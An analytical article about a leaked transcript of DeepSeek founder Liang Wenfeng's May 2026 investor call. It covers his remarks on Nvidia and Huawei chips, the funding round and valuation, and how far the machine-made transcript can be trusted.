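# Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks to investors on Nvidia chips and China's AI gap with the United States

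## DeepSeek, its first outside investors and its need for chips

Liang Wenfeng is the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 May 2026 he reportedly spoke online for nearly four hours to investors in the company's first outside funding round. A machine-generated transcript spread across the Chinese internet on 22 and 23 July, without confirmation from DeepSeek that it was accurate. In it, Liang says that DeepSeek wants every chip it can get from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI processors, and that chips from China's Huawei will soon be a workable substitute. He also attributes China's lag behind the United States in AI to a shortage of computing power.

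The remarks drew attention partly because Liang rarely speaks in public. A Reuters profile from January 2025, carried by Fidelity as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, counted two media interviews in two years and little else in public. Many people abroad had also taken DeepSeek as proof that a good AI laboratory could manage without the best chips, and its founder now appeared to be asking for more of them. The remarks also came at an awkward time for fundraising. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek had told prospective investors it was pausing its second funding round. The talks had resumed by early August, according to Zhang (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*.

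### From a hedge fund to an AI laboratory

Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, and studied electronics and communication engineering at Zhejiang University, where he earned a master's degree in 2010. He then worked on trading algorithms, started a small investment firm in 2013, and founded High-Flyer with college friends in 2015 (Lazarus, 2025, *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*). High-Flyer is a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. Its portfolio exceeded $13 billion by the end of 2021. It lost money after Chinese regulators tightened the rules on such funds, but reportedly still managed about $8 billion at the start of 2025.

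The fund bought more processors than it needed for trading. In his first public interview, with the journalist 于 (Yu Lili, 2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Liang said it started with one card (the Chinese trade's word for a single AI processor) and had 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019, and eventually 10,000. Its first supercomputer, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 processors. The second cost a billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Liang said a few cards would have been enough for investing alone, and attributed the rest to curiosity about how far AI could go. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many chips by mid-2022. One of Liang's business partners later told the Financial Times that nobody around him had taken the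 plan seriously.

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would move beyond investment, and a month later it set up DeepSeek to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches the full range of human abilities. High-Flyer funded the new company and supplied its chips.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers on an enormous scale. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few.

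In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next word. The program compares the prediction with the real word, works out how much each stored number contributed to the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Serving a model to users, which engineers call inference, is simpler because the numbers no longer change. The chips run each question through the model and produce the answer piece by piece. Training is a large cost that comes once per model, while the cost of serving grows with every user. A laboratory has to split its cards between the two, so the cards it uses to serve customers are not available to train the next model.

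No single card has the memory to hold a large model or the speed to train one. A job that takes 10,000 cards two months would take one card more than 1,600 years. Engineers therefore divide the work among thousands of cards, which must constantly exchange partial results, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. When Yu interviewed Liang, people in the industry commonly treated 10,000 A100s as the minimum for training a large model from scratch, and that covers only the final run. Liang said that copying a published model takes a few attempts and costs little, whereas research means running many experiments and comparing them. "For researchers, the thirst for compute [computing power] is never-ending," he said.

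Nvidia's hold on this market rests on software as well as hardware. Programmers write code for its chips in CUDA, a platform that Nvidia controls, and researchers around the world have spent years building tools on top of it. A rival's chip might compute just as fast and still be expensive to adopt, because a customer's engineers would have to rewrite and retest working code. Liang made a broader version of this point in his second interview, in July 2024, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He credited Nvidia's lead to the whole Western technical community and said that many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked a similar community.

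Export controls require a supplier to get a government licence before selling certain goods, or access to them, to certain buyers, and the government may refuse. The United States began applying them to advanced AI chips for China in October 2022, after High-Flyer had bought its A100s. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a reduced version of its next leading chip, the H100. The H100 itself was never legal to sell there, and Chinese companies could not lawfully buy it through foreign subsidiaries either, as Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst, told a committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek's papers mention only H800s, but Allen pointed out that the company would have a motive to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of US law. Industry sources had told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. This does not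 show that DeepSeek took part, but it makes the company's own account of its hardware weak evidence.

Liang had spoken openly about the chip constraint before the leaked remarks. Asked in July 2024 whether DeepSeek planned to raise capital, he answered that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The weight he gave to other causes did change. In the 2024 interview he estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times the computing power of the world's best for the same result, with a factor of two from weaker model design and training methods and another two from less efficient use of data. He also said then that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", a claim more about people and habits than about hardware.

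### The shock of January 2025

Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek until January 2025, when its models V3 and R1 appeared to match leading American ones. Its free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. DeepSeek said it had trained its latest model in two months for under $6 million, a small fraction of what its American rivals were thought to spend. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the Nasdaq index fell 3 percent (Ma, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, 27 January 2025). Investors had begun to doubt whether the hundreds of billions of dollars earmarked for AI infrastructure were necessary.

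The scare was based on real engineering advances. When a language model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far, which takes up a lot of a chip's memory. DeepSeek found a way to compress that record to between 5 and 13 percent of its usual size. It also built its models out of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given word. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* presents such efficiencies as a response to the export controls, saying that DeepSeek could not get enough chips and so learned to do more with the ones it had.

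The $6 million figure did not show that clever engineering could replace chips, though that was an easy conclusion to draw. It was the cost of training one model, and investors could learn little from it about the cost of the earlier research, which Liang had called the expensive part in 2023. DeepSeek was also not obviously short of hardware by ordinary standards. The chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess, cited by ChinaTalk, was that it had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, alleged that DeepSeek was using chips it should not have had. Efficient methods also make each chip more valuable, which is a reason to want more of them. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so a rival with ten times the hardware can adopt them too.

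### The first round

腾讯科技 (Tencent Tech) summarised Liang's old position on outside money as "no financing, no listing, no commercialisation" in *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. The interviews suggest a slightly less absolute position. In 2023 he said he had been talking to possible funders and had found that venture capitalists wanted products and a way to cash out sooner than a research company could offer. A year later he had no plans to raise money "in the short term".

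That changed in April 2026. The first figures to circulate were at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The Information (2026), an American technology publication, reported that by 8 May the target was as much as 50 billion yuan and Liang was planning to invest the most himself. The round closed in June at slightly more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion.

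Liang invested roughly 20 billion yuan of his own money. The internet group Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (界面新闻 (Jiemian), 2026), which has the fullest list, adds about 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and Monolith, and about 1.5 billion each from two smaller investment firms. China's state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested close to 1 billion. These sums add up to 51 billion yuan, matching the reported total.

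The outside investors got limited rights for their money. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, relaying The Information, describes a limited partnership that Liang manages. Investors put their capital into the partnership rather than DeepSeek itself, have no votes, and cannot sell for five years. Only the state fund invested directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. Reuters could not verify this at the time, but the company register later showed the same broad structure. 叶 (Ye Xiaodan, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* that the partnership owns 8.52 percent of DeepSeek and the state fund 0.28 percent. The state fund's stake is too small for its vote to decide much by itself. Liang's direct holding fell only from 34 to 31 percent, and a partnership that was already a shareholder kept another 60 percent.

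The journalist Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Financing Story*, heard that DeepSeek also wanted only yuan and at first set a minimum investment of 5 billion yuan, which it lowered to 1.5 billion because so few Chinese funds could invest that much. Liang's firmest demand was that investors not poach his staff or encourage them to leave and start companies. The terms largely address his complaint of 2023, because shareholders who can neither vote nor sell have little means of hurrying a research programme. He also says in the transcript that one reason for the round, unrelated to hardware, was that it made employees' share options worth enough to keep the team together.

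Most of the money DeepSeek raised was for computing infrastructure, hiring and model development, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). 证券时报 (Securities Times) reported in *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026) that DeepSeek was building its own data centre in Inner Mongolia and developing its own inference chip.

### What the investors paid for

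Press reports of DeepSeek's valuation range from about 325 billion yuan to well over 400 billion. The best figure, about 351 billion yuan ($52 billion), comes from a stock-exchange filing by Korrun, a luggage maker that had put a little money into one of the participating funds. According to the filing, the fund invested 2.9 billion yuan and received 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. Dividing the investment by the stake gives the post-money valuation, which includes the cash the investors had just put in. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gives a value of more than 350 billion yuan based on the same filing.

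Two other listed companies disclosed stakes at about the same time, and their filings seem to imply different valuations. Shanghai Securities News, in an article reposted by 开润股份资讯 (2026) as *DeepSeek估值到底多少？*, calculated valuations of 325 billion and 357 billion. One expert it consulted attributed the difference to rounding, while another thought that different batches of investors had paid different prices. Rounding is enough to explain the difference. The lower valuation is based on a stake of "0.04 percent", which could be anything from 0.035 to 0.045 percent and so fits any valuation between 289 and 371 billion. The higher one is based on a stake of "0.21 percent", which fits 349 to 366 billion. A single valuation of 351 billion is consistent with all three filings.

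The higher reported valuations are harder to reconcile with the filing. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) cites one unnamed source for a valuation of about 400 billion yuan after the investment. Tencent Tech reported 367.5 billion yuan before the investment, which implies nearly 420 billion after it. At either valuation, 2.9 billion yuan would have bought about 0.7 percent of DeepSeek, not the 0.83 percent in the filing.

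Even the good figure is only the price at which a chosen group of investors bought shares they could not vote or soon resell. Outsiders could not compare it with DeepSeek's earnings, because Korrun withheld the company's assets, revenue and profit from its filing as trade secrets. Liu reports that most of the investors had never met Liang and had their first chance to question him at a four-hour video meeting in May, which was limited to two people from each institution.

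## How the transcript got out and how far it can be trusted

### From a closed call to WeChat

DeepSeek held the meeting on Tencent's video-conferencing service after choosing most of its investors. It lasted 3 hours 44 minutes, according to Li Lei and Wen Menghua (李 and 温, 2026) in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Liang talked for the first two and a half hours and took questions for about another hour. Liu heard that one corporate investor spent ten minutes introducing himself and asking three long questions, and that Liang answered two, then had to ask what the third was.

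Partway through, the host begged the investors not to spread the figures or record their screens, according to kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a blog post based on the full text. By then, someone was already recording the audio. There should be few suspects, since each institution was limited to two people, but no account of the leak names the person responsible.

Some of Liang's remarks got out well before the transcript. The business writer 姚 (Yao Yun, 2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, cites a Bloomberg Law report from 22 May, two days after the meeting. Its unnamed sources said DeepSeek's managers had told prospective investors they would put breakthrough research ahead of short-term commercialisation. They also said Liang had repeated his commitment to AGI and to open source, which in AI means releasing models for anyone to run. On 18 June Liu described the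 "legendary four-hour meeting" for a Chinese publication called *elsewhere*, quoting a few remarks from memory and warning that the exact words might differ.

The PDF came a month later. It is 42 pages long, lists 20 May as the recording date and 16 July as the compilation date, and spread through WeChat groups on the evening of 22 July. At 11.33 that night a selection of 52 remarks appeared in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). Its editors said they had collected the remarks from several sources and that some of the wording might be slightly off.

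News sites picked up the story the next morning. At 8.50 a finance account on the Phoenix portal published a summary, 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). At 9.09, 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reprinted a story credited elsewhere with releasing the remarks. At 10.50 the technology site Huxiu published what it called the full text, 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). At 12.32 Phoenix's own technology desk published a selection of quotable lines, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Tencent Tech arranged 118 numbered remarks by subject, Jiemian published its own version, and Li and Wen's report appeared that evening.

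Momentum Works, whose newsletter covers Asia's digital economy, translated part of the question session into English the day after the PDF appeared. The China newsletter Sinocism (2026) used the AI model Claude to translate a version from the Chinese outlet Guiji Guancha Pro, then edited the result. The translation kuber.studio used was also by Claude.

### What the machines got wrong

According to a note in the PDF, which Yao quotes in full, a speech-recognition program transcribed an audio file called "deepseek 0520.m4a" and an AI tidied up the result. Nobody separated the speakers. The note warns that names and numbers may be wrong and refers readers to the original recording, but readers do not have it.

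Speech recognition picks the most likely written words for a stretch of sound. Mandarin has many words that sound alike, which makes errors more likely, and the risk grows when a speaker drops an English product name into a Chinese sentence. The AI then turns broken speech into smooth sentences, which hides misheard passages. It probably also cut a good deal. Li and Wen put the full text at 34,000 characters, or about 150 a minute over 224 minutes, while Mandarin speakers usually manage 200 or more. Liang's slow delivery and a short break would explain some of the difference.

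The lack of speaker labels matters most in the last hour, when investors were also talking. Versions set out as questions and answers depend on an editor's guess about who said what. In Momentum Works' translation, an investor asks how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between two goals. Liang's answer then moves without a break to AI models making things up, and then to the cost of labelling data. Someone presumably asked about those too, but the questions are missing.

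Some of the errors are easy to spot. Liang tells a story about a model that DeepSeek first priced high, for fear of too much demand, and then cut to a quarter of the price, to cheers in the company's group chat. Huxiu's text calls the model "DDCP", but DeepSeek has no model of that name. Phoenix Tech changed it to "DCP" and explained the letters as decode context parallelism, which is a way of dividing work among chips and could not have a price. 机构调研记 changed it to "DeepSeek V4", and elsewhere wrote "one of our models". V4 is a reasonable guess, but "DDCP" could just as well be a mistranscription of "DeepSeek". The story itself is the same in all four versions.

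A reversed sentence about open source is a worse error because it reads naturally. Liang has been explaining that giving things up helps DeepSeek in the long run. In Huxiu's text, he then says that "not open-sourcing" is the same and can be seen as a concession to others. He goes on to describe how happy this concession makes his employees, other companies and the public. Keeping models closed would not please any of them, so the "not", a single syllable in Chinese, has to be a mistake. In elsewhere's version, open source is the concession.

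Another slip seems to have misled a translator. The investor who asked about dividing researchers spoke of a coding agent catching up with what Momentum Works translates as the "MILES/office level", which its editors explain as a reference to DeepSeek's own training software. But the investor was asking about catching up with someone else. "Mythos" and "Opus", two of Anthropic's models, fit the sounds and the sense. They also fit Liang's reply, in which he calls the "office" target fairly certain and the other only a goal.

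One estimate about chips contains a garbled phrase. In both Phoenix Tech's version and Li and Wen's, Liang says that training a model "as large as AI" would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The word "AI" must have replaced a company's name, possibly OpenAI, but the text does not establish whose model Liang meant.

The mistakes also help show where each version came from. Tencent Tech printed the same stray "not" as Huxiu. As an investor, Tencent presumably had people at the meeting, so its news site could have had a separate record, but the shared error suggests that both sites used the same machine-made text. In Li and Wen's version, some of the most common characters, including the one for "one", are look-alikes from a part of Unicode meant for dictionary radicals. These look-alikes often appear when someone copies Chinese text out of a PDF, and they are also in the passages that Yao copied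 from the leaked file.

Phoenix Tech's version introduces a new error. Where Liang says that open-sourcing at Zhipu, a Chinese rival, feels "forced" (迫), Phoenix Tech has "chased" (追). The two characters look similar but sound nothing alike, so a person, or software that extracts text from images, misread the word. The main Chinese versions of 23 July therefore look like copies of one document, and their agreement adds very little to its credibility.

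### Evidence that the meeting and the words are real

The strongest support comes from Li and Wen, who report that institutions invested in DeepSeek confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. They do not name the institutions or describe what the checking involved. The Chinese wording could mean one institution or several, and EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) uses the singular. Someone who had listened to Liang for nearly four hours would easily recognise the talk two months later, but would find it much harder to vouch for every number in it.

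Liu's June article is a useful check because it appeared four weeks before the compilation date on the PDF. The investors Liu heard from remembered Liang calling his team "a group of very ordinary people". They also remembered an argument about greed: if AGI came to account for 20 percent of GDP, a company that wanted 5 percent would lose to one that wanted 1, which would lose to one that wanted 0.1. Both passages are in the transcript, the second with the same four numbers. A forger could have taken them from Liu, but would have had to write tens of thousands of characters around them, add believable mishearings, and fool people who had been at the meeting.

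The transcript also sounds like Liang's earlier interviews, though this is weaker evidence of authenticity than it seems. As Yao points out, Liang's public image is so settled that people who know it can predict his answer to a new question, which makes him easy to imitate. Yao singles out a line that fits the image less well, in which Liang says DeepSeek is a company after all and has to survive.

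None of the early corroboration covers chips. Liu's and Bloomberg Law's sources talked about research, open source and the team, and elsewhere's 52 remarks do not mention Nvidia, Huawei or how many cards there were. The evidence for the chip passages is the PDF itself and the general assurance that investors gave Li and Wen.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a recording. Huxiu told its readers that it had no audio to check the text against, and Yao searched Chinese and foreign sites without finding any. Two English-language newsletters refer to audio. Linas describes working from "an English transcription of the audio", checked against the Chinese text, and Momentum Works' disclaimer mentions a "recording". But Momentum Works' introduction shows that its staff had read a PDF, and Linas may have used "audio" just as loosely.

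DeepSeek had not replied to Li and Wen's questions when their report appeared, and Bloomberg did not confirm the posts. The company had still not officially confirmed the document on 26 July, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026), and EconoTimes was still citing that report on 22 October. Yao had expected the silence because DeepSeek rarely responds to anything, so it is weak evidence. Still, with its second funding round at stake, the company would have had a good reason to say so if the text were forged.

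kuber.studio considers whether DeepSeek might have leaked the transcript on purpose. The text flatters Liang, it came out soon after a fundraising, and a host pleading for secrecy makes it all the more convincing. The author thinks an investor probably leaked it, and the pause in the second round supports that view, since a company planting good publicity would be unlikely to interrupt its own fundraising to do it. The dull explanation fits best: somebody on the call recorded it, and a machine typed it up.

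### What editors changed or left out

Chinese editors did not all print the same text, and the differences tend to be in the sensitive passages. Li and Wen kept Liang's statement that Zhipu's open-sourcing is "not entirely the same" as DeepSeek's but left out the part about its feeling forced. Another full copy in circulation has asterisks in place of Zhipu's name. Several versions omit Liang's count of DeepSeek's chips, which he gives in "H-equivalents", after Nvidia's H series.

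| Version | Model in the price-cut story | Zhipu's open-sourcing | DeepSeek's stock of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| elsewhere | "one of our models" | no comparison | not given |
| 机构调研记 | "DeepSeek V4" | no comparison | not given |
| Huxiu | "DDCP" | feels "forced" | 20,000 H-equivalents |
| Phoenix Tech | "DCP" | feels "chased" | 20,000 H-equivalents |
| Li and Wen | not in their account of the talk | "not entirely the same" | not in their account of the talk |

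In the full text, Liang gives the 20,000 figure and then asks how many cards DeepSeek needs. Tencent Tech's section on computing power starts at that question. Momentum Works' editors said they found the transcript "more sensitive in some areas" and published only some of the questions. In one of them, an investor asks how long China will need to overcome its shortage of computing power, but the printed answer covers only talent and the number of Chinese AI companies. Li and Wen's version of the same answer begins with "the first question" but includes no second. According to kuber.studio's summary of the full text, Liang expects the shortage of Chinese chip-making capacity to fade within five years, which may be the missing part of his answer.

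The most sensitive phrase is "noncompliant cards", an English rendering of what Liang supposedly called the chips that DeepSeek can buy. Phoenix Tech includes nine remarks on computing power, some of them quite frank about Nvidia and Huawei, but the phrase does not appear there, in elsewhere's selection or in Li and Wen's account of the talk. All three are selections, so editors may have left it out to save space or avoid legal trouble. Still, none of them provides the original Chinese to check the translation against. That is a real weakness because "noncompliant" could refer to American rules, Chinese rules or a technical standard.

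There is little evidence that anyone removed the transcript. According to kuber.studio, the original WeChat post disappeared after about a day. The author does not say who deleted it, and it could have been the person who posted it or WeChat itself, possibly after a complaint. Large Chinese news sites published long extracts under their own names on 23 July, so a general ban that day is unlikely.

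### Which parts to rely on

The most reliable statements are the ones that Liang made repeatedly and that people reported before the PDF existed. He said that he wants AGI more than revenue, that restraint improves DeepSeek's chances, and that keeping the team together is essential. His view that China lags mainly for lack of resources is nearly as reliable. It appears in both elsewhere's selection and the versions that clearly come from the PDF, and he argues for it at length, so it can't be the result of a single misheard word.

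The transcript's numbers are easier to trust when they can be checked against each other. Liang says that DeepSeek sets its prices so that equipment pays for itself in ten months, that this means earning six times the cost, and that an Nvidia card lasts about five years, which is six times ten months. He also says that a model the size of the leading American ones needs 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, and elsewhere that four Huawei cards do the work of one Nvidia card, which is the same ratio. If the transcription software had gotten these figures wrong, they would probably not agree.

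The figure of 20,000 H-equivalents is less reliable. Liang gives the number twice in the same passage, so the program probably transcribed it correctly, but he does not say which H-series chip he is using as the unit, and some are several times faster than others. The figure also changed meaning as it spread. The description that Huxiu's page supplies to search engines presents 20,000 as the total for all of China.

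The figures for model size, measured in activated parameters (the stored numbers a model uses for each word), are less reliable. One full copy of the text gives the sizes DeepSeek hopes to reach next as 150, 156 and 255 billion, which is an implausible sequence. kuber.studio simplifies this to a range of 150 to 250 billion. It also puts DeepSeek's current models at about 47 billion, while Phoenix Tech gives only "several tens" of billions. The length of China's lag behind the United States is also uncertain because Liang gives several conflicting figures in a single remark, and that confusion may well be his own rather than a transcription error.

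Any claim that depends on a single word, such as a product name, a stray "not" or "noncompliant", needs to be checked against the recording. Even a perfect transcript would prove only that Liang said something, not that it was true. When he puts the largest American model at about 800 billion activated parameters, he is estimating a competitor's figure while speaking to investors who were about to give him money for chips.

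## What Liang said about depending on Nvidia

Chinese media such as Yicai reported that Liang had talked about relying on Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune (2026). In the transcript, he mentions relying on Nvidia only to claim that DeepSeek has almost stopped relying on its software. DeepSeek still needs the hardware, and Liang complains that it can't find enough Nvidia cards to spend its money on.

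### 20,000 H-equivalents

Partway through his opening talk, Liang tells the investors that keeping the team together is DeepSeek's only core interest. He then says the company lacks resources, meaning chips. In the full Chinese text hosted by Gelonghui, a financial information site, he says DeepSeek has about 20,000 H-equivalents. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, and some machines might still be on their way. He says DeepSeek had fairly little compute in 2025 and is now expanding "very aggressively". It expects large batches over the next few months, which he says will be "basically all Nvidia".

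Liang's figure of 20,000 H-equivalents measures computing power rather than the number of cards. The H100, H800 and H200 all do roughly the same number of calculations per second, and the H200 differs mainly in its memory. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after Washington tightened its rules in 2023, does only about 15 percent as many. If Liang meant any of the first three, the total computing power is about the same. If he meant the H20, DeepSeek had the equivalent of only about 3,000 H100s.

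Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* converts the figure to roughly 20,000 H100s. That is a reasonable guess, since few people would measure by the weakest chip in a series, but we can't tell much from it about what DeepSeek owns. The stock is probably mixed, because the word "equivalent" would be unnecessary if all the cards were of one type. It could include older or newer Nvidia chips, or Chinese ones.

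The figure is surprisingly low. If most of the 20,000 had only just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-equivalents at the start of the spring. That is hard to reconcile with Dylan Patel's guess of more than 50,000 Hopper chips in early 2025. H20s are also Hopper chips, which explains part of the difference, but they would have to make up more than nine in ten of Patel's 50,000 to explain all of it. Patel was also estimating how many chips DeepSeek had access to, which could include chips that High-Flyer owned or that DeepSeek rented. If that doesn't explain the rest, either Patel's estimate was too high or Liang's figure was too low.

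Liang's colleagues clearly regarded these figures as sensitive. When the host asked for secrecy, the only example he gave was the number of cards. Phoenix Tech published a selection of the remarks that includes the 20,000 figure but omits the sentence about the coming batches being nearly all Nvidia.

### Money that is hard to spend

Liang said DeepSeek needs as many cards as it can afford. He has no schedule for spending the money from the first funding round and will buy whatever is available at a reasonable price. He would be very happy to spend it all within six months, but he doesn't expect to, because cards are hard to find and expensive. He is willing to pay "a certain premium", but not just any price. He said that if DeepSeek could spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) this year, its purchasing department would have done an outstanding job.

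Even in that best case, the company would have spent well under half of the 50 billion yuan from the first round on cards by the end of 2026. Some of the rest would pay for staff and buildings, but the figure still supports his claim that supply was a tighter limit than money. He had little reason to invent this problem, since investors who have just put in money don't usually want to hear that the company will struggle to use it.

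He gives a financial reason for hurrying. Money in the bank earns about 2 percent a year, he says, while an Nvidia card pays for itself in ten months. (The Chinese text has "ten months of social cost", but the phrases for "social cost" and "recover the cost" sound very similar, and only the second makes sense.) On those figures, 100 yuan left in the bank for ten months would grow to a little under 102 yuan, while 100 yuan spent on cards would be fully recovered and DeepSeek would still have the cards, with more than four years of use left.

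According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek published an analysis in February 2025 that put revenue from its R1 model at $562,027 a day, with a profit margin of 545 percent. That makes revenue about six and a half times the cost, close to the sixfold figure Liang gave the investors. But DeepSeek's calculation was theoretical. It assumed that users paid the full R1 price for everything, when many used the service free or at a discount.

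The bigger problem is that a card only pays for itself if customers are paying to use it. To recover 20 billion yuan in ten months, DeepSeek would need revenue of about $3.5 billion a year. The Information put its annualised revenue at $400 million or more in the summer of 2026. Liang tells the investors that, with the current technology, demand rather than compute will eventually limit sales to businesses. He also suggests that more cards would help sales reach several hundred million dollars, so he may think that compute limits sales now and demand will limit them later. The ten-month return also can't apply to most of the cards he wants, because they are largely for experiments and for training bigger models, which bring in no revenue directly.

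An investor could reasonably accept that, because the first round was a bet on research and training models requires hardware. But Liang's comparison with a bank deposit makes buying cards sound nearly riskless, which it is not.

DeepSeek could also reduce its dependence by designing its own chips, but Liang says he hopes to avoid this. He argues that a company that runs power stations doesn't have to build generators as long as it can buy them at a reasonable price. Whether DeepSeek goes into chips will depend on how much it stands to gain. Its reported work on an inference chip suggests it may have decided that the price was no longer reasonable, or that it could not count on the supply.

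### Five years for Nvidia, three for Huawei

An investor asks whether a cluster of 10,000 cards built today might be out of date in three years. Liang replies that a company can write off Nvidia's cards over five years and Huawei's over three at most. Writing off a card means spreading its price over the years it remains useful. He says Huawei's 950 is good this year and will be acceptable next year, but after that it will probably use too much electricity to be worth running. Its useful life is shorter because it is already about two years behind Nvidia's chips.

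Liang does not work out what this means for the choice between the two suppliers. If the same amount of computing power costs P from Nvidia and Q from Huawei, the Nvidia cards cost P/5 a year over five years, and the Huawei cards cost Q/3 a year over three. Huawei is cheaper per year only if Q is less than 0.6P. Its price would therefore have to be more than 40 percent below Nvidia's, and lower still once electricity is included.

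Liang expects a Huawei 950 supernode (many cards linked to work as one machine) to cost perhaps 50 or 100 percent more than the Nvidia systems it would replace, and says that even 200 percent more wouldn't matter. His claim about the ten-month payback makes this more plausible. If the same computing power earns the same income whoever made the chips, it brings in P every ten months, or 6P over Nvidia's five years and 3.6P over Huawei's three.

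| Price of the computing power | Yearly cost | Income over its life, as a multiple of price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia at P | 0.20P | 6.0 |
| Huawei at 0.6P | 0.20P | 6.0 |
| Huawei at 1.5P (50 percent more) | 0.50P | 2.4 |
| Huawei at 2P (100 percent more) | 0.67P | 1.8 |
| Huawei at 3P (200 percent more) | 1.00P | 1.2 |

So at the prices Liang mentions, Huawei's cards would cost two and a half to five times as much per year and could still bring in more than their purchase price. At 200 percent more, the margin is so thin that electricity costs could wipe it out. The calculation also assumes that every card has paying customers throughout its life, which is doubtful for the reasons above.

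This helps explain how Liang can be relaxed about Huawei's prices and still prefer Nvidia. Nvidia's cards are a much better buy when both are available, but an expensive Huawei card can still be better than none if Nvidia's run out. Liang makes a similar point about his larger rivals, Tencent and Alibaba. He says any B200 (an Nvidia Blackwell chip) they could get at a reasonable price would be worth having, but he doubts they can get them.

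### "Noncompliant cards"

Liang's most contentious remark comes late in the meeting, after the host points him to investors' questions in the chat. One asks how long AGI will take and whether Chinese hardware can catch up by then. Liang first says that Huawei has allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its 950 chips, which he thinks he can say publicly. He says the big internet companies are getting about ten times as many and need them more.

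He then says that DeepSeek "can buy some noncompliant cards" (不合规的卡 in the copy on Gelonghui). He concludes that DeepSeek is buying the 950 mainly to help Huawei develop its software ecosystem. ChinaTalk translates the remark almost identically, as "acquire some noncompliant chips", and also takes the context to mean that the larger companies need Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek has this other option.

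The translation is sound, since *hegui* (合规) is the everyday Chinese business term for complying with rules, and companies use it in the names of their compliance departments. But Liang doesn't say whose rules or which chips he means, who sells the chips, or how many DeepSeek could get. He says only that DeepSeek *can* buy them, so he may have been describing purchases already made or an option that his competitors don't have.

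Liang most likely meant American export controls. They are the best-known rules about AI chips in China, and they fit the contrast with the internet companies. A group with foreign shareholders, foreign customers and business partners in the United States has more to lose from breaking them than a private laboratory that gives its models away. If so, Liang was telling investors that DeepSeek could get chips that nobody was licensed to supply to it. Saying that would be damaging, but it would not be evidence of any particular purchase.

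Chinese rules could also explain the contrast. If Beijing wants companies to buy domestic chips, it can put more pressure on Tencent or Alibaba than on a much smaller laboratory. A technical standard is a poor explanation, because a large company could use a nonstandard card as easily as DeepSeek could.

Liang may also have said the opposite. The "not" in "noncompliant" could be a transcription error, like the stray one in his remarks on open source. Without it, he would be saying that DeepSeek can buy some *compliant* cards, presumably Nvidia models that Washington allowed. That reading is harmless, but it weakens the surrounding argument, because the big internet companies could buy compliant cards too. A small laboratory might need so few cards that the permitted ones were enough, but Liang had just explained at length that he could never get enough. "Noncompliant" is therefore probably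 right, and he probably meant American rules, but neither is certain enough to support an accusation.

### What American officials have alleged

The suspicion that DeepSeek has restricted chips is much older than the transcript. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that DeepSeek's model reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States barred from export to China. The committee was largely repeating estimates already in circulation. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's instructions on what it could sell and where.

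Two months later, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get around the export controls and had large numbers of H100s. Nvidia disputed this. Its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

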